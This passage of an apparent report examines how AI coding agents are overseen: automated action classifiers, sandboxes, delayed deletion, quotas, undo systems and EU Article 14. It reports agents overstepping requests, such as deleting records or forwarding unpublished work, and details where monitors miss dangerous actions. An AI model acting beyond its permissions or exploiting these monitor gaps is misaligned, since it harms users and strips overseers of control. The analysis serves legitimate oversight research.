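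A program could do some of this reading if the agent had to predict the results before the rehearsal. In the database job, the agent assumes that none of the 4,000 customers has ever ordered, so it should predict that it will delete no invoices. The rehearsal deletes 1,800. A program can compare those two numbers without understanding the database, much as the Pennsylvania robot compared each movement with its expected result and stopped when they differed. The user would then have to look at one surprising number instead of 4,000 names. However, the comparison would find no difference if the company kept its phone customers' invoices in another system.

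## Automated checks, delays and undo in place of a human veto

A designer can also stop relying on a fast, attentive reviewer. A program can check each action at machine speed, a delay can give a slow reviewer time to object, and an undo function can reverse an action if the objection comes after it has run.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In this mode, a second model, the classifier, checks actions automatically, but most actions never reach it. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules and an allow-list of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It also permits edits to most files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. The classifier judges the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.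 While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends the user's broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows every Python command.

The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it would block, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

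The classifier judges a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does, which is better than a prompt that shows only the script's name. One decision still covers the whole batch, though. When a script picks its own targets, the classifier, like a user at a prompt, can check only the rule for choosing them.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes three checks on work passed to a subagent. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, because inside the subagent the main agent's instruction would look like the user's own. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules, and finally the finished work. If it finds a problem in the finished work, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

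When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually gets a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the action in that prompt turns auto mode back on, so the user may decide on only one action before the classifier takes over again. If no user was present, the March design ended the run at either limit, but in the current version the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

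Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes some of the few exception signals a user gets. The classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time. The instruction can therefore be lost when the program condenses a long conversation, as Summer Yue's order to wait was. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code stores outside the conversation.

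### Two misses in ten

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. With both stages, the check stops about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. After most of these mistakes, the agent only has to try again. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of the dangerous calls, but it would also block some 850 harmless ones. A person spending ten seconds on each call would need about 28 hours, and would stop one or two of the dangerous ones if she did no better than Anthropic's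 paid testers.

The 17% figure rests on about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) objects more generally that vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of code changes, but may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history to get it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a better model can't always fix this, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to settle the question. They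 also claim that no deployed product relies on a model alone to judge safety, which seems to conflict with auto mode. Their point about missing information still holds, because a classifier can't know that a company's phone customers have no "last order" date unless somebody has written it down.

The check does worst on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's,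 but they do suggest that a user who writes vague instructions should expect auto mode to miss more than two in ten dangerous actions.

Adding a second automated reviewer may not help much. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this on 1,215 access requests with known answers. The better of two reviewers alone wrongly approved one request. Requiring both to approve removed that error but also blocked 171 more requests that the rules allowed. They point out that users may switch the check off if it repeatedly refuses valid requests.

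### What the flagged sessions show

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

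This is the best available evidence about harm in ordinary work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, so they would look worse even if both methods were equally good.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic didn't publish what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison doesn't show which mode is safer per session.

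Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. After changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote to test it.

### Sandboxes, and OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, starts with a sandbox. The operating system confines the agent's commands to certain folders and cuts off the network, so most work needs no approval. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox alone removes 93% of the possible prompts, and a second model reviews the rest. That model refused 7 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues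 say, Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that gets more context than Anthropic's classifier, including the results of earlier tool calls, and can look things up itself. Codex interrupts the agent if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also checks.

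Auto-review caught 90.3% of a set of invented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Anthropic reported 83%, but on real cases, which may be harder to judge. The closest to a direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using web pages and files with planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check at all, so most of the gap comes from the models rather than the checks. None of these figures measure ordinary mistakes, which are the more common problem for someone supervising an agent.

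A sandbox limits where harm can happen but doesn't prevent harm inside it. Auto-review never checks actions that the sandbox already allows, so an agent can delete the only copy of a project file without a review.

### Running the command before judging it

Both vendors' checks are based mostly on a command's text, but the same command can clear out temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that makes a command's changes final only after checking them. Caper copies the state of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network off, and lists what changed. A second model then compares the changes with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why.

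The researchers ran Caper and other systems on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of coding tasks that can lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of those 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
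| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees its changes and can undo them | 21.2% | 35.3% | none |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode ran here with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so its row doesn't describe the product Anthropic sells. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. The researchers designed the second set to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command, which favours their own method. They also ran each task only once.

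Caper's advantage came from observing the changes. When a model had to predict them from the command and its files, harm was just as low, at 3.9%, but the check blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The check seems to refuse commands when the prediction is uncertain.

The whole process typically takes under four seconds per command. Running 200 commands in a row takes about twelve minutes, compared with more than three hours if each command is held for 60 seconds. But Caper can only postpone effects inside its copy. If an agent tried to delete records from a company's live database over the network, Caper could only stop it by refusing the connection.

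### Buying time

Soft deletion gives the supervisor days instead of seconds to recover a record. The program marks the record as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it later. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions from its dashboard worked this way. The agent finishes its job at full speed, without waiting for approval.

The right length depends on how long errors take to come to light, more than on how fast anyone can react. If the time until somebody notices a wrong deletion averages $D$ and varies at random in the usual exponential pattern, a hold of length $W$ saves a share

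$$1 - e^{-W/D}$$

If wrong deletions take ten days on average to notice, a 48-hour hold saves 18% of them and a 30-day hold saves 95%. A short hold is enough when the loss breaks something at once, as at PocketOS, but it does little for errors that go unnoticed at first. Storage is usually cheap, so expense is rarely the main problem with a long hold. A company that has promised to erase a customer's data can't keep it hidden indefinitely, and the hold protects nothing if the agent's own credentials let it erase the hidden records too.

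Delayed sending does the same for messages and payments, but the delay can't be extended as far. A newsletter can wait in an outbox for an hour, but a reply in a live chat can't. Because the countdowns can run at the same time, holding 4,000 emails for an hour delays the job by only an hour. During that hour the user needs to see the number of emails in the queue, because 4,000 messages from a job that should have sent none are a clear sign of a problem.

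A quota on irreversible operations doesn't depend on anyone noticing. If the program lets the agents complete at most $Q$ such operations before a person renews the allowance, the exposure becomes

$$E = \min(n \times r \times T,\ Q)$$

With a quota of 20 deletions, a job that would wrongly remove 4,000 customers stops after 20, however long the user takes to react. The user then has 20 records to check and restore.

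A deletion quota should cover all agents together, because twenty agents with separate quotas of 20 records can delete 400. It should count records rather than commands, because a single command can delete 4,000 records, and the number is usually available only from the database. A quota that renews every hour limits the speed of the damage but not its size. At 20 records an hour, an agent working around the clock would delete all 4,000 customer records in a little over eight days. OpenAI took longer than that to discover what its agents had done at Hugging Face.

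Quotas also interrupt legitimate large jobs, and users who have to raise a limit every night will raise it permanently. One remedy is to set limits according to the job. An agent that tidies temporary files may need to delete thousands of files but send no emails, while an assistant that books travel may need to make two payments but delete nothing.

A program can trigger an automatic pause, like a market halt, without understanding what is wrong. Claude Code and Codex have rules of this type that stop them after repeated refusals, but these rules respond only to errors the check has already caught. A pause triggered by unusually many deletions or above-normal spending would also catch some errors that the check had approved.

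### Undoing an action afterwards

Restoring a backup to reverse a deletion usually also erases changes made since the backup. If an agent deletes customer records at two o'clock and the company restores the database at five from a copy made just before the deletion, it loses three hours of new orders. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the same problem with small files and databases. Restoring a whole file brought back the original text but erased later edits. Merging the old and new versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the merge program left the decision to a person.

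They set three conditions for an exact undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Of 59 recorded cases in which an agent had added text to a file, 15 met the conditions, and restoring a saved copy worked in all 15. These were simulations on simple private files, so the perfect result reflects the narrow conditions more than the reliability of undo in general.

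An undo also helps only if somebody decides to use it. In the Caper study, a rival system, YoloFS, showed the agent its changes after each command and let it reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. With YoloFS, 22.5% of the tasks were completed safely, compared with 60.8% with Caper, where a separate model decided whether to undo changes before the agent could build on the result.

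A long job needs a way to reverse several steps. One approach, borrowed from databases, groups steps into transactions, so that either every step in a transaction takes effect or all of them are reversed. *POLAR* (2026) describes an example, STRATUS, in which an undo agent lists the actions taken and works back through them if a measure of the system's health gets worse. Where an exact reversal is impossible, a compensating action makes up for the first one, as a refund does for a payment. Another system, SagaLLM, prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* itself works out a recovery sequence before the action and shows it to the person who has to approve it, which is useful because a missing sequence is a warning.

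Undo can go wrong if the agent's memory doesn't match the world. An agent that remembers deleting invoices will carry on as if they were gone, even after a program has restored them. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context together with its environment, and keeps a note of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. The mismatch can also occur before any undo. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on 12 workflows at this point, between the change and the acknowledgement. One remedy it compares is giving each request a unique key, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

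Working undo systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that rollback was the rarest capability. Reversing effects on the outside world, such as payments, was even rarer.

### What no undo reaches

Restoring a backup cannot undo an email that someone has already read. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reverse, and placed 115 in the last. That class includes sending content to outsiders, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards. The labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed a sample with an AI's help, his ratings matched only 75 of 148 labels, and most of the ratings that differed were stricter.

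A fifth of the tools is a far larger share than the 0.8% of calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's records, because most of the calls agents make are for reading and editing. Delay matters most for those rare irreversible calls. Leaked passwords are a partial exception because a company can replace them, though it can't tell what somebody copied before then.

Harm can also be permanent even when the data is recoverable, as it was for the people who lost their Saturday to the PocketOS deletion. Compensation has the same limit, since a refund for a wrongly cancelled flight doesn't undo the passenger missing a wedding.

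## Arguments over where human oversight belongs when there is no time to intervene

A supervisor who can't stop an action in time or undo it later can still decide beforehand what the agent may do, leave the checking to a program, or bar agents from taking that kind of action. Writers on oversight disagree about which to recommend, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they want different things from a human supervisor.

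### Rules before the action, inspection after it

Baum and colleagues argue that most of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the agent acts. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, it moves from monitoring and intervening to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers delegate to staff in much the same way, but employees pick up unstated expectations from colleagues and can explain how they understood an instruction. With an agent, the user has to put much more in writing.

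The user writes a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the job, what the agent may and may not do, the values that should guide it when the rules don't cover a situation, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She intervenes during the work only when one of those conditions applies. Permissions, sandboxes and automatic tripwires enforce the agenda where they can. She later revises the agenda after comparing it with the agent's record.

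The proposal draws on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 theory of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. "Tracking" requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant people's reasons were different. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An approved action can still respond to the wrong reasons, much as a self-driving car can brake and merge correctly while ignoring its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

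Baum and colleagues describe a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, including meeting requests. Suppose the agent receives 100 requests in a week, 20 of them from students, and declines 30, including 15 from students. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. Only the totals show that the agent declined 75% of the students' requests and 19% of the others. If the leader reviews the week's record, she can add a rule that protects supervision meetings.

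Inspection works here because she can still meet the students next week. In the same example, the agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to six correspondents, each time for a plausible reason, and she sees the pattern only after all six have it. The agenda protects her only if it already required the agent to ask before sending unpublished work, and if software enforced that rule.

People don't write such rules well at the first attempt. The users in Yan's experiment mostly put the decision off until later, but they never revised their rules, and Baum and colleagues' method depends on revision. Baum and colleagues list two open questions: how people write agendas in practice, and when inspectors lose vigilance. The hand-back conditions are a weaker point. Most of the agents that overstepped in Zhang and colleagues' tests did so without asking anything, so a condition that relies on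 the agent to notice its own uncertainty will often fail.

Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that their framework creates an illusion of control. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file records without changing what its agents do. They acknowledge this risk and say that the framework makes the illusion easier to identify but does not prevent it. A real agenda gives reasons, a real inspection looks at patterns across many actions, and the user must answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

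The tracking condition suggests a more practical test, in which the research leader adds the rule about students and reruns the agent on last week's requests in a simulation. If the agent declines the same 15 students, the rule has had no effect on those decisions. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft agendas this way, though passing such a test wouldn't show that the rules cover cases nobody has thought of.

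### A supervisor who gets worse at the job

Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works, which is the part of the job that Baum and colleagues want to reduce. But they argue that agent design makes people bad at this, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to judge a fast stream of plans, commands and messages, and the more the agent does for her, the less she practises the skills she needs to judge it.

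They also hypothesize a feedback loop. A tired user approves quickly, and a developer treats her approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next model on them. That model learns to produce what tired users approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users then check even less.

The remedies add friction at chosen moments and protect the supervisor's attention. For example, the user could write down how many inactive customers she expects before seeing the agent's list. If she writes 3,000 and the agent proposes to delete 4,000, she has a reason to check the list. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related changes together, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers, practicing regularly without AI, and not letting anyone who benefits from an action approve it. A company could also plant known errors, called canaries, and give reviewers who miss them a break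 or more training, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

Their evidence for lasting harm to the supervisor is thin. Much of it comes from self-reports and from studies of other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They question the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. That difference explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

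There is better evidence that conditions affect attention. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed a third of the threats, and players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's paid testers missed far more, but the players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands.

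The game doesn't show how people behave at work, because its players chose to take part and some caught threats by refusing nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. But the gap between the players' results and the testers' makes it hard to treat the testers' result as a fixed limit on human ability. Canaries might close part of that gap by making dangerous requests less rare. They would also add prompts, which many users already switch off, so they help only where users can't easily do so.

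### Replacing the supervisor

Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from its experiment and made an automated check the default. Willison quotes the company's Cat Wu as saying that, for planted instructions and data theft, the risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". An automated check also avoids the lapses in concentration that people can have after fifty prompts. If a human reviewer rarely catches anything the program misses, asking her takes time and gives her employer a false sense of security.

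This is persuasive for routine commands, but the average reviewer is a low standard. The same experiment doesn't show how the check would compare with someone who sees three well-explained requests a day. A shared check also has the same blind spot for every user. If an attacker finds a request that fools it, that request will probably work against other users too, whereas individual reviewers would make different mistakes. But the vendor can fix the blind spot for all users at once.

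Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), and Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies. The dispute is over whether a person can make the remaining decisions well enough to justify the interruption.

### Keeping some actions closed

Another answer is to hold back the most dangerous actions until someone can review them properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome; without these, approval is largely a formality. It recommends restricting what can happen without further authorisation, so that reviewers can focus on the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

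A person's presence alone doesn't satisfy those conditions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers approving targets proposed by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified anyone. The timing of the review also matters. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". By one coder's count, only 6 of the 63 public documents they reviewed clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 2 clearly described a way to recover afterwards.

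Reviewing one agent's irreversible actions before they run could take little time. A busy agent might make about eight irreversible calls a day, which would take 16 minutes to review at two minutes each. Twenty such agents would need more than five hours of review a day, so reviewer load would again be a problem. The estimate also assumes that a program can identify the irreversible calls.

When an action is held for approval, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on its result. In the database example, deleting the customers would wait for approval, and so would deleting their invoices, but the agent could keep tidying unrelated programs. After approval, the software would recheck the waiting steps against current data.

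*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action of a long-running agent. It recommends set points for human decisions, chosen by risk and reversibility, and gradually looser approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Proving reliability takes a long time when the actions are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 irreversible actions wrong, a company would need about 3,000 in a row without a mistake. At eight a day, that takes just over a year, and a new model would restart the count. Undetected errors also make an agent's record look better than it is.

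Baum and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. They say a user should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't be made to follow a written agenda or if she can't inspect and correct it. They think the record of current agents suggests that these requirements are not yet met.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU AI Act already requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button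 or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the postponed dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers stand-alone systems and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, Article 14 binds nobody, and even afterwards it will not cover every agent. Deleting a small company's database or selling a keyboard is probably not a high-risk use, although the harm can be serious for the people involved.

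Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. A kill switch that acts on a trigger works only if somebody has anticipated and specified the triggering event, which is difficult for an agent in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They add that the Act leaves a gap between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them, but deployers have no clear duty to carry out the specified measures. They must still appoint competent overseers, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise.

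The objection to kill switches doesn't apply to every design. A quota on deletions stops a faulty agent even if nobody foresaw the fault, and killing the processes did stop OpenClaw. The difficulty is usually stopping an agent before it does harm, which Article 14's stop button doesn't guarantee. The objection to rollback is right for sent messages and leaked data, but a rollback did restore Replit's database. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) identifies another weakness of emergency stops, that they end the whole process, and favours interventions that let the system resume.

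Baum and colleagues read Article 14 more generously. They argue that a written agenda, readable records and automatic hand-backs can provide the abilities it lists. Their reading depends largely on whether setting limits beforehand counts as overseeing systems "during the period in which they are in use", as the article requires. They say it does, because each job includes instruction, action and inspection, and all three are part of use. They leave open whether an agent that does not meet their requirements would also violate the law.

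Article 14 could also leave a person responsible for failures she could not realistically prevent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a legal analysis by Fink that calls such an overseer a "liability sponge". A company might then appoint a reviewer and spend less on safeguards that work.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Experiments could settle several of these disputes. Mitchell and colleagues expect better conditions to restore a supervisor's attention, while those who favour replacing the supervisor assume that little would change. To test this, researchers could give the same professional developers rare or frequent canaries, and plain or detailed prompts, and compare their performance with that of an automated check on the same commands. The case for setting rules in advance depends on whether people improve their rules after inspecting an agent's work, and on whether the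 agent then behaves differently. Researchers could measure both, along with the share of irreversible actions that a program can recognise before they run.

Better measurements wouldn't settle what a human supervisor is for. If her only purpose is to prevent harm, a program that prevents more harm should replace her. Someone who believes a person must authorise a grave act, such as an attack on a human target, will object to the program however accurate it is. Baum and colleagues emphasise answering for the outcome. They hold that a user owes an explanation to the people her agent harms even if she took every reasonable precaution, but deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. A user could let a program do all the checking and still owe that explanation.

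The sides also disagree about how much delay safety is worth, which depends on whose losses count. Sixteen minutes of review a day is about 61 hours over 230 working days. A user who counts only her own time would accept the review if it prevented one loss a year that would take her more than 61 hours to repair. She might refuse if most of the loss would fall on others, as it did on the car-rental customers who arrived to find no record of their bookings. Those customers would probably choose the delay, but companies don't consult them when setting an agent's permissions.
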